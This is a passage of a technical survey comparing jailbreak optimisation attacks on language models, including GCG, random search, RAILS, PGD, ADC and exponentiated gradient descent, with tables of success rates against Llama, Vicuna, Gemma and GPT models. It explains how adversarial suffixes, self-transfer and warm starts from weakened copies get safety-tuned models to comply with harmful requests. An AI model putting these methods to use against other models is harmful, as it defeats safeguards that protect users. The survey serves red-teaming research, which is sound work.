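GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then computes the exact loss for a random sample of them. Zou and colleagues compared it only with other methods that use gradients, so their results don't show how much the shortlist adds to random search. Since 2024, several groups have skipped the gradient and drawn swaps from the whole vocabulary. Their success rates on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 range from 37.5% to 100%, and the differences come mostly from what each group added to the search.

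### Random search with a hand-written prompt

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025; first released in 2024) reports the highest figure. Its attack puts each harmful request into a hand-written prompt and appends a 25-token suffix. At each step, the search changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change if it makes the first word of the target more likely. A run tests at most 10,000 new suffixes, one per step, whereas GCG's standard 500 steps take 256,000 forward passes. The search needs only output probabilities, so it also worked on OpenAI models with secret weights.

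The third part of the attack is self-transfer, which starts the search on harder requests from a suffix that worked on an easy one. The table gives success rates in per cent on 50 requests. A response counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it the top score.

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and search | Prompt, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 50 | 100 |
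| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | not given | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | not needed | not needed |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model on which Andriushchenko and colleagues had tuned the prompt, the search contributed nothing. On Llama-3, the prompt never worked alone, and adding the search raised the success rate to 100%. The main results don't include random search without the prompt, so they don't show whether the search could have done this alone. The prompt may have made the target much more likely from the start, leaving less for the search to improve. On Llama-2, the search worked on only half of the requests until self-transfer gave it better starting points.

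The prompt mattered most on R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. The standard prompt succeeded 8% of the time, and adding search and self-transfer raised this only to 12%. A different prompt succeeded 90% of the time without search and 100% with it. The standard prompt never worked on GPT-4o, but a version rewritten for that model worked on 72% of requests without search.

The same three researchers won the 2024 competition to find planted strings in versions of Llama 2. They used random search without a hand-written prompt, and made it practical by cutting the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the five models.

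### What the NP-hardness theorem covers

In *Functional Homotopy*, Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) compared random search with GCG, without a special prompt. They first proved that finding the best input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a small neural network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", holds. The network receives 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not C" as 1 − C. For each clause, it adds the three values and caps the sum at 1. It then adds the results for all clauses and outputs the negative of that total.

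For example, a puzzle might have the two clauses "A or B or not C" and "not A or not B or C". If A and B are true and C is false, the first clause adds up to 3, which the cap reduces to 1, and the second adds up to 0, so the output is −1. If only A is true, each clause counts as 1 and the output is −2, the lowest possible. With k clauses, the output reaches −k only if the input solves the puzzle. A method that could quickly find the best input for any network could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle. Wang and colleagues argue that a language model could contain such a network and that the network could control the probability of the target.

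They call the theorem "model-agnostic" because it assumes nothing about the model, which also limits it. The theorem covers networks built to encode hard puzzles, and it doesn't show that Llama-2 or any other trained model is one of them. Attackers can also settle for any suffix that works, even if a better one exists. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, simple searches succeeded on almost every request to Vicuna and Mistral.

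The theorem applies equally to searches with and without gradients, so it can't show which is better. Wang and colleagues conclude from it that an efficient search probably has to exploit the structure of the particular problem. The gradient is one source of information about that structure, if it is accurate enough.

### How well the gradient ranks tokens

To measure how accurately the gradient ranks tokens, Wang and colleagues took 20 harmful requests and picked four random suffix positions for each. At each of these 80 positions, they tried every token in the vocabulary and ranked the tokens by true loss. For Llama-3, which has 128,256 tokens, this took more than ten million forward passes. They then compared the true ranking with the gradient's ranking and with a random order.

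They compared the two lists using rank-biased overlap, which is the share of tokens common to the top d of both lists, averaged over all values of d. Identical lists score 1.

| Ranking | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.517 | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.507 |
| Random order | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.498 | 0.50 |

The gradient ranks tokens barely better than chance on this measure, whereas an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite found that gradient rankings on image models typically score above 0.90.

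The result depends on how the average weights each depth, though. Rank-biased overlap normally has a setting that gives more weight to the top of the lists, and the paper doesn't state its value. The scores for random orderings strongly suggest that every depth counted equally. Two random orderings of 32,000 tokens have almost nothing in common in their top 100, so a measure that concentrated on the top would score them near 0. They scored about 0.50, as equal weighting would produce, and so did random orderings of Llama-3's much larger vocabulary.

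With equal weights, the top of the list hardly affects the score. If the gradient ranked the best 256 tokens perfectly and put all the others in random order, GCG would have an ideal shortlist, but the ranking would score only about 0.535 on Llama-2 and 0.511 on Llama-3. The Llama-3 figure is lower than the 0.517 that Wang and colleagues measured.

A good but imperfect shortlist would barely change the test's score. If an attacker picks 256 of Llama-2's tokens at random, about two of them will be among the best 256. A shortlist with 26 of the best 256 would be far more useful, but it would raise the score by only about 0.003. The test is therefore good evidence that the gradient can't order the whole vocabulary, but weak evidence about the few hundred tokens the gradient ranks highest, which are the only ones GCG uses.

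### Success rates with and without the gradient

Wang and colleagues also attacked the four models with GCG and with a version that draws replacement tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. Both methods select swaps by computing the exact loss for each candidate. The test set had 200 harmful requests, and a judge model classified each response as compliant or not. On Mistral and Vicuna, both methods succeeded at least 98.5% of the time within 500 steps, so their success rates could differ by at most 1.5 percentage points. The table gives the percentage success rates on the other two models.

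| Method | Llama-3, 500 steps | Llama-3, 1,000 steps | Llama-2, 500 steps | Llama-2, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.5 | 59.0 | 53.5 | 63.5 |
| Random swaps | 33.5 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Random swaps with warm starts | 46.0 | 76.5 | 86.5 | 99.5 |

Wang and colleagues describe the gradient's benefit as marginal. After 1,000 steps, however, GCG led random swaps by 12 percentage points on Llama-3 and by 26 on Llama-2. (Another table in the paper gives GCG 69.5% on Llama-2, which would make the lead 32 points.)

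They also point out that a step with a gradient took 85% longer, so 500 steps of GCG took about as long as 925 steps with random swaps. The closest comparison in the table is between GCG at 500 steps and random swaps at 1,000, which gives random swaps a little more time. On Llama-3, random swaps were ahead by 47.0% to 44.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On Llama-2, GCG was still ahead by 53.5% to 37.5%. "Marginal" is therefore a fair description of the result at equal time on Llama-3, but not on Llama-2.

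The comparison at equal time also depends on the batch size. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so it should add less than 1% to a step that runs 512 exact tests, as in GCG's original settings. An 85% increase suggests that each step tested far fewer candidates, or that the code spent the extra time on something else. With large batches, comparing at equal steps would be fairer.

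The gradient may not explain the whole gap, however. Wang and colleagues describe a random search that tries replacements at a single position in each step, whereas GCG tries them across the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues had found that searching all positions made a large difference against Llama 2. If the code matches the description, some of GCG's lead comes from searching more positions at each step.

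### Warm starts from weakened models

The last row of the table shows the method that gave *Functional Homotopy* its name. Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests and save copies along the way, ranging from nearly intact to badly weakened. They find a suffix for a weak copy, which is easy, and use it as the starting point for an attack on a stronger one. They repeat this until they reach the original model. Neighbouring copies differ only slightly, so a suffix that works on one should need only a few changes to work on the next.

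Starting the search from a good suffix raised the success rate of random swaps from 47.0% to 76.5% on Llama-3 and from 37.5% to 99.5% on Llama-2. With the same kind of start, GCG reached 77.5% on Llama-3 and 99.0% on Llama-2, so the gradient made almost no difference, even at an equal number of steps.

The method takes more computation than the table suggests, because the step counts leave out failed attempts on intermediate copies. The fine-tuning took only about 20 minutes for all 200 requests. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, so an attacker who can use these warm starts can also compute gradients. Self-transfer gives a similar benefit without the weights, since it only needs an easier request.

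### How a poor ranking can give a useful shortlist

GCG keeps only the best swap from each sample, so a ranking that is wrong about most tokens can still help, as long as the shortlist contains more of the rare good tokens than a random sample would.

Cardoso and colleagues tested where the good swaps fall in the gradient's ranking. They were looking for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2, so the results may not carry over fully to attacks on refusal. For each intermediate prompt in saved GCG runs on 50 features, they sampled 64 new swaps from the 1,024 with the highest gradient ranking and recorded which ones increased the activation.

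Within this shortlist, swaps ranked near the bottom were almost as likely to help as those near the top, but the largest improvements clustered near the top. When Cardoso and colleagues instead drew tokens from the entire vocabulary, those the gradient ranked highly helped more often than the rest. The gradient also systematically gave very poor ranks to some tokens that did help, mostly punctuation and formatting.

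A shortlist chosen by gradient can make random search much more effective even if most of its tokens are useless. As a toy example, suppose one in 1,000 tokens at a position would lower the loss, which is 32 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000. Suppose the shortlist has 250 tokens and contains five of these, or one in 50. It omits 27 of the 32 good tokens, and 245 of its 250 tokens would not lower the loss. But 64 random draws from the shortlist have a 73% chance of including a good token, compared with 6% for 64 draws from the whole vocabulary.

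If one token in 20 lowered the loss, 64 random draws from the whole vocabulary would have a 96% chance of including at least one such token, and the gradient's shortlist would add little. The gradient should matter most when improvements are rare, as they probably are on a well-defended model or late in a search. This would explain why random swaps did as well as GCG on Vicuna and Mistral but fell behind on Llama-2. It would also explain why warm starts removed the difference, if many swaps improve a good starting suffix. None of these studies measured how common improving swaps were on each model, so this explanation is an inference.

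### Better gradients

If the gradient contributes to GCG's success, a more accurate gradient should improve the results without extra exact tests. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* by adjusting the backward pass in two ways. They call the combination GCG-LSGM-LILA†, shortened here to I-GCG. Other papers use the name I-GCG for a different method by Jia and colleagues.

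The first adjustment changes how the gradient passes through the blocks of a language model. Each block adds the output of a module R to its own input z, giving z + R(z), so the gradient flows back by two routes, directly through z and through R. Li and colleagues found that the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions in most blocks of Llama-2. They then changed one token of a prompt and copied the resulting values into the original computation, one route at a time. Changes on the direct route affected the loss much more than changes through R. I-GCG therefore halves R's contribution to the gradient.

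The second adjustment uses a middle layer's internal state at the last token of the prompt. I-GCG compares this state with its value at the start of the search and favours tokens that would push it further in the same direction. When Li and colleagues altered suffixes at random, movement in this direction strongly predicted a lower loss, with an absolute correlation above 0.7 from the 16th layer onward. Using the states at all positions gave a much weaker correlation, and steering the search with them produced fewer exact matches than ordinary GCG.

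The table shows results on Llama-2-7B for 100 requests, with a judge model assessing attack success.

| Method | Candidates per step | Exact match | Attack success | Time per suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, original settings | 512 | 60% | 44% | 85 minutes |
| GCG | 20 | 54% | 38% | 3 minutes |
| First adjustment | 20 | 72% | 62% | 3 minutes |
| Second adjustment | 20 | 70% | 59% | 3 minutes |
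| Both (I-GCG) | 20 | 87% | 68% | 3 minutes |

The methods in the last four rows use the same number of exact tests and differ only in how they compute the gradient, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence that the gradient's quality matters. The shortlists held only four tokens per position, so the search relied on the very top of the ranking. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, I-GCG raised exact matches from 37% to 62%, compared with 58% for ordinary GCG with 512 candidates.

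Li and colleagues also searched for single suffixes that work on many requests, running each method ten times on Llama-2-7B. I-GCG's average success rate was 60.3%, compared with 26.7% for GCG. But GCG's runs ranged from 0.4% to 55.8% and I-GCG's from 35.2% to 86.9%, so one run of each could have put either method ahead.

### A penalty for distance

In *Faster-GCG*, a different team (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) kept the gradient as it was and corrected the ranking. In a version of the paper that includes models from 2026, they compared predicted and true rankings within the shortlist and found an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This fits the nearly even spread of improvements that Cardoso and colleagues found.

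Faster-GCG adds a penalty to each predicted change, proportional to the distance between the old and new embeddings. The earlier example with the loss e² shows why this helps. The current token was at 1, and the gradient predicted a change of −8 for the token at −3 and −1.6 for the token at 0.2, although only moving to 0.2 would lower the loss. The distances are 4 and 0.8. With a penalty of 3 per unit of distance, the scores become +4 and +0.8, and the better token ranks first because its score is lower. On Llama-2, the penalty raised agreement within the shortlist from 0.044 to 0.285.

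The method also draws high-ranked tokens more often and never tests the same suffix twice. In tests on Llama-2 with 64 candidates per step, favouring high-ranked tokens barely helped with GCG's ordinary ranking, lowering the average loss from 0.350 to 0.347. With the distance penalty, it lowered the loss from 0.309 to 0.268. Without the rule against repeats, the full method's loss rose to 0.563, probably because a search that concentrates on a few tokens keeps returning to the same suffixes.

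The advantage nearly disappeared as the number of exact tests increased. At 512 candidates per step, GCG's average loss was 0.247 and Faster-GCG's was 0.244. The better ranking mostly reduced the number of tests the search needed, and with 64 candidates each suffix took 7 minutes instead of 49. The gains in success rate on newer models were also small at 64 candidates. On Qwen3.5-4B, released in February 2026, *Faster-GCG* reports 78.7% for the new method and 77.9% for GCG. A version that had 40 free tokens instead of 20, and could also put them before the request, reached 88.7%.

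### Cheaper, less accurate gradients

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient with a rough prediction. A fitted linear formula estimates the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass, so the attack needs no backward pass. The paper tests this both in GCG and in attacks that adjust the embeddings directly. The table gives success rates in per cent on a standard set of harmful requests.

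| Attack | Qwen2.5-3B, true gradient | Qwen2.5-3B, predicted | Llama-2-7B, true gradient | Llama-2-7B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gradient steps on embeddings | 72.1 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 15.4 |
| GCG | 49.4 | 50.9 | 17.2 | 19.4 |

The predicted gradients greatly weakened the embedding attack, which follows the gradient without checking the result. GCG did about as well with predicted gradients as with true ones, and found successful suffixes 2 to 2.4 times as fast. It may have done well because it evaluates the suggestions exactly and discards most of the bad ones. But Ciosek and colleagues trained a separate formula for each attack, so the one for GCG may have been more accurate.

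They also didn't test GCG with randomly chosen candidates. Their random baseline was a suffix of random tokens with no search, which succeeded 5.9% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 8.1% on Llama-2. The experiment therefore can't show whether the gradients helped by producing a good shortlist or whether the exact tests would have worked nearly as well with any shortlist.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. In its tests on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, gradient-guided swaps disrupted the models more than random swaps at the same positions. But each guided swap was the most harmful of up to 50 that the researchers had tested exactly, while each random swap was a single draw. To isolate the gradient's contribution, they would have needed to compare each guided swap with the most harmful of 50 random swaps.

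### RAILS

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compares random search with GCG, using exact selection for both. Its method, RAILS, tests 1,024 random token swaps at each step and keeps the one with the lowest loss, without using gradients or a hand-written prompt. On Llama-2-7B, with the same suffix length and a budget of 250,000 evaluations each, the basic RAILS search succeeded 42% of the time (±4 points) and GCG 45% (±5 points).

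This is hard to reconcile with the 26-point gap that Wang and colleagues found on the same model. The larger batch may explain part of the difference. In the toy calculation where one swap in 1,000 helps, 1,024 random draws have a 64% chance of including a helpful one, compared with 6% for 64 draws. The two groups also used different requests, and Wang and colleagues may have restricted random search to one position per step. *Claudini* later ran both kinds of search at equal compute.

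The full version of RAILS reached 80% in the same test, but this result is no longer directly comparable with GCG's 45%. RAILS stores every suffix it has tested. At the end it selects 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from different stages of the search. It tries these on the source model, uses a judge to discard the ones that fail, and makes its final attack with up to 20 of the rest. In a direct attack, the source model is the target itself, so RAILS has up to 100 attempts to find a suffix that works, while GCG had only one.

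This selection accounts for nearly all of the improvement. RAILS also uses a new loss that heavily penalises a suffix as soon as the model's most probable output departs from the target. The success rate fell only from 80% to 77% without that loss, and to 78% with a single final attempt after the selection. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that the gap between a low loss and a harmful answer matters more than access to gradients. Their results support this for Llama-2, and GCG would probably have gained from the same selection.

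They also report rates of up to 92.7% for RAILS on Llama-3, against 9.0% for GCG. They took the GCG figure from earlier work, but Wang and colleagues had measured 59.0% for GCG on a Llama-3 model of the same size, so the difference reflects how the attacks were evaluated more than the attacks themselves.

Random search has a clear practical advantage over GCG, which can add up gradients from several models only if they share a vocabulary. RAILS works with text, which each model can split into its own tokens, so it can optimise one suffix on models with different vocabularies. Suffixes that Nurlanov and colleagues optimised jointly on Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen succeeded on 51.2% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 31.7% for the best single source model. For GPT-4 Turbo, the best combination replaced Llama-2 with Llama-3, which raised the rate from 12.2% to 22.0%. The percentages are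 consistent with a test set of only 41 requests, in which case the second increase is from five successes to nine.

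## 2024 and 2025: gradient descent with rounding error kept small

While some groups were removing the gradient from token search, others returned to gradient descent on mixtures of tokens, as in GBDA. Three methods from 2024 and 2025 do this. To keep the rounding error small, they gradually push each mixture towards a single token and test a rounded text at every step.

### Projected gradient descent on tokens

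Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack on image classifiers. Geisler and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024 by adjusting the token weights at each position. Their attack repeats six steps:

1. Run the model on the current mixtures and compute the gradient of the target loss with respect to every weight.
2. Subtract a small multiple of the gradient from the weights.
3. At each position, move the weights to the nearest valid mixture, in which no weight is negative and the total is 1.
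4. If a mixture is still too spread out, concentrate it.
5. Round each mixture to its heaviest token.
6. Run the model on the rounded text, and keep this text if its loss is the lowest so far.

Suppose one position holds a mixture of three tokens. The gradient with respect to their weights is (−3, −1, 2) and the step size is 0.1.

| Stage | cat | dog | tree | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current mixture | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
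| After the gradient step | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | not a valid mixture |
| After the first projection | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| After the second projection | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| After rounding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the gradient step, the weights add up to 1.2. The first projection subtracts the same amount from every weight, here 0.1, and replaces negative results with zero, so "tree" drops out of the mixture. The softmax function in GBDA can make a weight tiny but never zero.

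The second projection limits the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. This is the probability that two random draws from the mixture give different tokens, so it is 0 for a real token. If the index is above the limit, PGD moves the weights away from the even mixture of the remaining tokens, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0) here. With a limit of 0.32, the distance from that point has to grow by half, and (0.7, 0.3, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0). With more tokens this can make some weights negative, so PGD then repeats the first projection and may need several steps to get down to the limit. (The published pseudocode has the comparison the wrong way round, apparently by mistake, and would spread out concentrated mixtures instead.)

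Such a limit would help in the earlier example with the loss e², where tokens A, B and C had embeddings of −1, 1 and 0.4. With the Gini index limited to 0.32, a mixture of A and B must be at least 80% one token, so its loss is at least 0.36 instead of 0. A mixture of 80% C and 20% A has a loss of 0.014, and it rounds to C, the best real token.

PGD can also change the length of the suffix. Each position has a number between 0 and 1 that scales its influence in the model's attention layers, so gradient descent can gradually add or remove a token. If the search goes too long without improving, it restarts from the best real text it has found.

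### Results on Vicuna

Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GCG and GBDA on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna 1.3 after 60 seconds of computing per request.

| Method | Attack success | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD's lead over GCG is about four requests, which could easily be chance. But earlier gradient descent on mixtures had done far worse than GCG, and here it did about as well. Vicuna was an easy target, though. GCG ran at 0.3 steps per second, so it had time for only about 18 token swaps, and it still succeeded on 83% of requests. The other models in the study were two versions of Falcon, neither known for strong safety tuning. Geisler and colleagues say PGD is up to ten times faster than GCG.

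This advantage depends on attacking many requests together. PGD worked on 25 requests at once, and the researchers divided the total time by 25, so 60 seconds per request means the whole batch ran for 25 minutes. A single request would probably take PGD much longer than a minute because most of the chip would sit idle, whereas GCG can fill the chip with candidates for one request. The reported times are therefore more relevant to a developer testing a model on hundreds of requests than to somebody who wants one suffix.

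In an example on Falcon, the projections cut the number of tokens with non-zero weight in each position's mixture from about 65,000 to about 10. That would still leave 10²⁰ possible texts for a 20-token suffix, and PGD sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better one.

Geisler and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The average loss was 0.092 with a fixed length and no limit on the Gini index, 0.085 with variable length, and 0.078 with both features. These differences are within the margin of error, and all three losses correspond to a probability of more than 90% for the target. They concluded that most of the gain over GBDA came from PGD's relaxation, which adjusts the weights directly and projects them back to a valid mixture.

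That conclusion is by elimination, because the test did not remove the other differences between PGD and GBDA, such as PGD's restarts from its best text. The evidence is clearer that the limit on the Gini index, the part designed specifically to reduce rounding error, made little difference on Vicuna. The first projection already sets most weights to zero, which may be enough on an easy model.

### GBDA's two scores

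Zou and colleagues had measured a 4% success rate for GBDA on single harmful requests to Vicuna, a tenth of the figure here. The two experiments differed in tuning and in the measure of success, and possibly in the version of the model.

To tune GBDA, Geisler and colleagues tried 256 configurations, twice as many as for PGD, on 50 of the 100 requests. GBDA could also take about 1,760 steps in 60 seconds, compared with 500 steps in Zou and colleagues' earlier study, although that study ran 16 sequences in parallel. Better settings may have helped, but GBDA still barely achieved a meaningful probability of producing the target. However, Geisler and colleagues plotted medians, which can stay near zero even if 40% of the runs succeed, so this result is weaker evidence against tuning than it seems.

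The model version is a less likely cause. Zou and colleagues published before Vicuna 1.5 came out, so both groups must have attacked versions based on the first LLaMA. Small differences between those versions, or in the choice of requests, could still have changed the score.

The different measures of success could explain the whole gap. Geisler and colleagues counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, whereas Zou and colleagues required a reasonable effort to comply. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of harmful requests and its own judge model. On its standard requests, phrase matching agreed with human labels 71% of the time, while the judge model agreed 94.5% of the time. According to the judge model, GBDA succeeded on 16.3% of these requests to the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, compared with 21.5% when the requests were sent with no suffix,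 so GBDA's suffixes apparently lowered the success rate.

If GBDA truly succeeded 16.3% of the time, phrase matching would give a score of 40% by counting just 28% of the failures as successes. In *JailbreakBench*, it counted 64.2% of harmless responses as successes. The measure is therefore most likely the main cause of the gap, but confirming this would require scoring the same GBDA responses both ways.

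PGD's result on Vicuna doesn't have this problem, because a later experiment with *HarmBench*'s judge gave almost the same figure.

### Plain PGD and GCG on Llama models

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) provides the comparison on stronger safety tuning that was missing in 2024. The paper is mainly about a new objective based on rewards, but it uses PGD and GCG with the ordinary target loss as baselines. The table gives success rates in per cent on the 200 standard requests in *HarmBench*.

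| Model | GCG | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5, 7B | 86 | 87 |
| Gemma 1.1, 2B | 57 | 56 |
| Gemma 1.1, 7B | 63 | 54 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 32 | 17 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 35 | 57 |

PGD matched GCG on Vicuna and the smaller Gemma, did about half as well as GCG on Llama 2, and clearly beat it on Llama 3. With 200 requests, the gaps on both Llama models are unlikely to be due to chance. PGD therefore worked on more than just weakly protected models, but its success on Vicuna didn't predict how it would compare with GCG on other models.

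The comparison was uneven. GCG had 20 free tokens after the request, while PGD had 25 before it and 25 after it. The extra tokens may explain some of PGD's lead on Llama 3, but PGD had the same extra tokens on Llama 2 and lost. PGD also had a disadvantage, because it used much less computation. Each of its 5,000 steps takes a forward and a backward pass on the mixtures and a forward pass on the rounded text. That is about 15,000 passes, compared with more than 256,000 for GCG's 500 steps. The researchers also kept the settings from the 2024 study, where they had tuned PGD on Vicuna.

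Geisler and colleagues point out that a GCG step always changes exactly one token, which may matter when comparing it with PGD. A PGD step adjusts the weights at every position, so it can change many tokens at once or leave the rounded text unchanged. Their version of PGD adjusts the strength of the second projection according to the rounding error, measured as the difference between the loss on the mixtures and the loss on the rounded text.

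### ADC

*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADC, a method that mixes fewer tokens at each position as the model gets more of the target tokens right. If the model currently gets m target tokens wrong, each position may mix about S = exp(m) tokens. ADC keeps the S largest weights, sets the others to zero and rescales those it kept to add up to 1.

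With 11 wrong tokens, S is about 60,000, more than Llama 2's whole vocabulary, so there is no restriction. With two wrong tokens, S is 7.4, and with none it is 1, which leaves a real token at every position. For fractions, ADC varies the number between positions. With one wrong token, S is 2.7, so in a 20-token suffix, 14 random positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two. (The paper also describes S as the exponential of the loss, which likewise approaches 1 as the attack succeeds.)

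This schedule made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded when Hu and colleagues fixed the number of tokens per position instead.

| Tokens per position | Vicuna 1.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1 | 29.0 |
| Always 2 | 98.8 | 62.3 |
| Always 3 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive | 99.8 | 96.2 |

On Llama 2, one token per position probably gives gradient descent too little freedom, and three probably leave too much rounding error. On Vicuna, two or three tokens per position worked almost as well as the adaptive rule, which fits the finding that limiting the Gini index improved PGD only a little on that model.

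Like PGD, ADC adjusts the token weights directly. Hu and colleagues argue that softmax scores, as used in GBDA, make it hard for a token to regain weight once it has lost it. The gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's weight, so if the weight has fallen to 0.001, the score receives about a thousandth of the gradient. With direct weights, a token at zero still gets its full gradient and can regain weight at the next step. This might explain much of PGD's advantage over GBDA, but neither paper's ablations test it separately. Optimisers that rescale gradients would also reduce this disadvantage of softmax scores.

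ADC depends heavily on momentum, which adds a share of the previous steps to each new one. Without momentum, its success rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%. In the default setting, a gradient's influence halves about every 69 steps, so ADC effectively follows an average of gradients from many different mixtures. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gradient at any one sparse mixture isn't very informative, which agrees with other groups' finding that gradients rank single token swaps poorly.

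In the main comparison, ADC ran from 16 random starting points at once, for up to 5,000 steps each. This takes at most 240,000 passes through the model, or 93% of the 257,000 that GCG needs. (The paper gives a figure ten times higher for GCG, but its percentages match the lower one.) A variant called ADC+ uses eight starting points, then runs 100 steps of GCG from the best result if none has succeeded. It uses 67% as much compute as GCG. All three methods optimized 20 tokens, and a judge model scored the responses to harmful requests. The table gives success rates in per cent.

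| Model | Task | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Harmful requests | 53.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Llama 2 | Exact strings | 41.3 | 32.6 | 75.4 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Harmful requests | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Exact strings | 90.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Zephyr | Harmful requests | 98.1 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr | Exact strings | 52.4 | 92.9 | 98.4 |

ADC's use of several starting points may explain much of its success on harmful requests to Llama 2. If each start had an independent 18% chance of success, at least one of 16 would succeed about 96% of the time. PGD succeeded 17% of the time on Llama 2 with a single run, so the two methods may differ less per run than their overall success rates suggest. This calculation is optimistic because real requests vary in difficulty. The comparison with GCG is still fair in terms of computation, since ADC's many runs together took no more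 than one run of GCG.

The results for exact strings on Llama 2 are the most informative. ADC did worse than GCG there. Hu and colleagues note that ADC slows down when the loss is already low, and they blame its large, fixed step size. Switching to GCG for the last 100 steps (ADC+) more than doubled the success rate, even with half as many starting points. Gradient descent got close to a solution, and exact tests of single swaps then reached it. ADC+ also beat GCG alone by 34 points, so the mixtures must have supplied much better starting points than GCG usually has.

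ADC+ succeeded on 92% of the standard requests in *HarmBench* against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with a published 34.5% for GCG. Against R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG, ADC+ succeeded on 26.5% and GCG on none. Because ADC+ combines gradient descent with GCG, these figures don't show how well gradient descent works without GCG. *Claudini* later tested plain ADC, PGD and GCG with equal compute budgets.

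### Exponentiated gradient descent

PGD and ADC both take a step that produces invalid weights and then repair them. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, avoid negative weights by multiplying instead of subtracting. For a weight w with gradient g and a step size η, the update is

new weight = w × exp(−η × g) / Z,

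where Z is the number that makes the weights at that position add up to 1. In the earlier example, with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), gradient (−3, −1, 2) and a step size of 0.1, the new weights are about (0.58, 0.28, 0.14). "Tree" loses weight but stays in the mixture, whereas PGD removed it in one step.

Multiplying a weight never makes it exactly zero, so the mixtures need another push towards single tokens. Biswas and colleagues report that PGD's limit on the Gini index still left a large rounding error, so they add two terms to the loss instead. One is the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position, which is 0.69 if that weight is 0.5 and 0.11 if it is 0.9. The other depends on the entropy of the mixture, but with the sign printed in the paper it would reward spreading the weights out, so the first term probably causes most of the concentration. Both terms become stronger during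 the search. Adding them raised the average largest weight significantly.

The paper also proves that the basic update converges to a point where the gradient is zero, if the model is smooth enough and the steps are small. But such a point may be a poor solution, and because the theorem concerns mixtures, it doesn't rule out a large rounding error. The theorem also doesn't cover the version in the experiments, which uses Adam, a common optimiser that rescales gradients according to their recent size.

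Biswas and colleagues tested the method on 200 requests, 50 from each of four datasets. They also tested the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues, but replaced each optimised embedding with the nearest real token at the end. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | GCG | PGD | Embedding attack, rounded | Exponentiated gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 20.5 |
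| Vicuna 1.5 | 25.5 | 29.5 | 19.0 | 31.5 |
| Mistral | 49.5 | 46.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| Falcon | 47.5 | 25.0 | 19.5 | 50.5 |
| MPT | 43.0 | 24.5 | 20.5 | 45.5 |

These rates are far lower than in the other studies because the criterion was strict. One model had to classify the response as harmful, and another had to give it a harm score above 5. With a threshold of 10, the new method still led on four models, but GCG led on MPT by 42.0% to 39.0%. Most of the new method's leads over GCG are small enough to be chance on any one model, but it was also faster.

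The comparison with PGD is less reliable. Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version of PGD because the original code wasn't public. They also ran every method for the same number of steps, which they chose after seeing their own method converge within a few hundred. PGD's inventors ran it for 5,000 steps on the Llama models.

The embedding attack gives a rough idea of how much rounding at the end lowers the success rate. Without rounding, it succeeded on up to 100% of requests to Llama 2 in experiments by Schwinn and colleagues, though they used a much more lenient measure of success. With rounding, it succeeded on 6% here.

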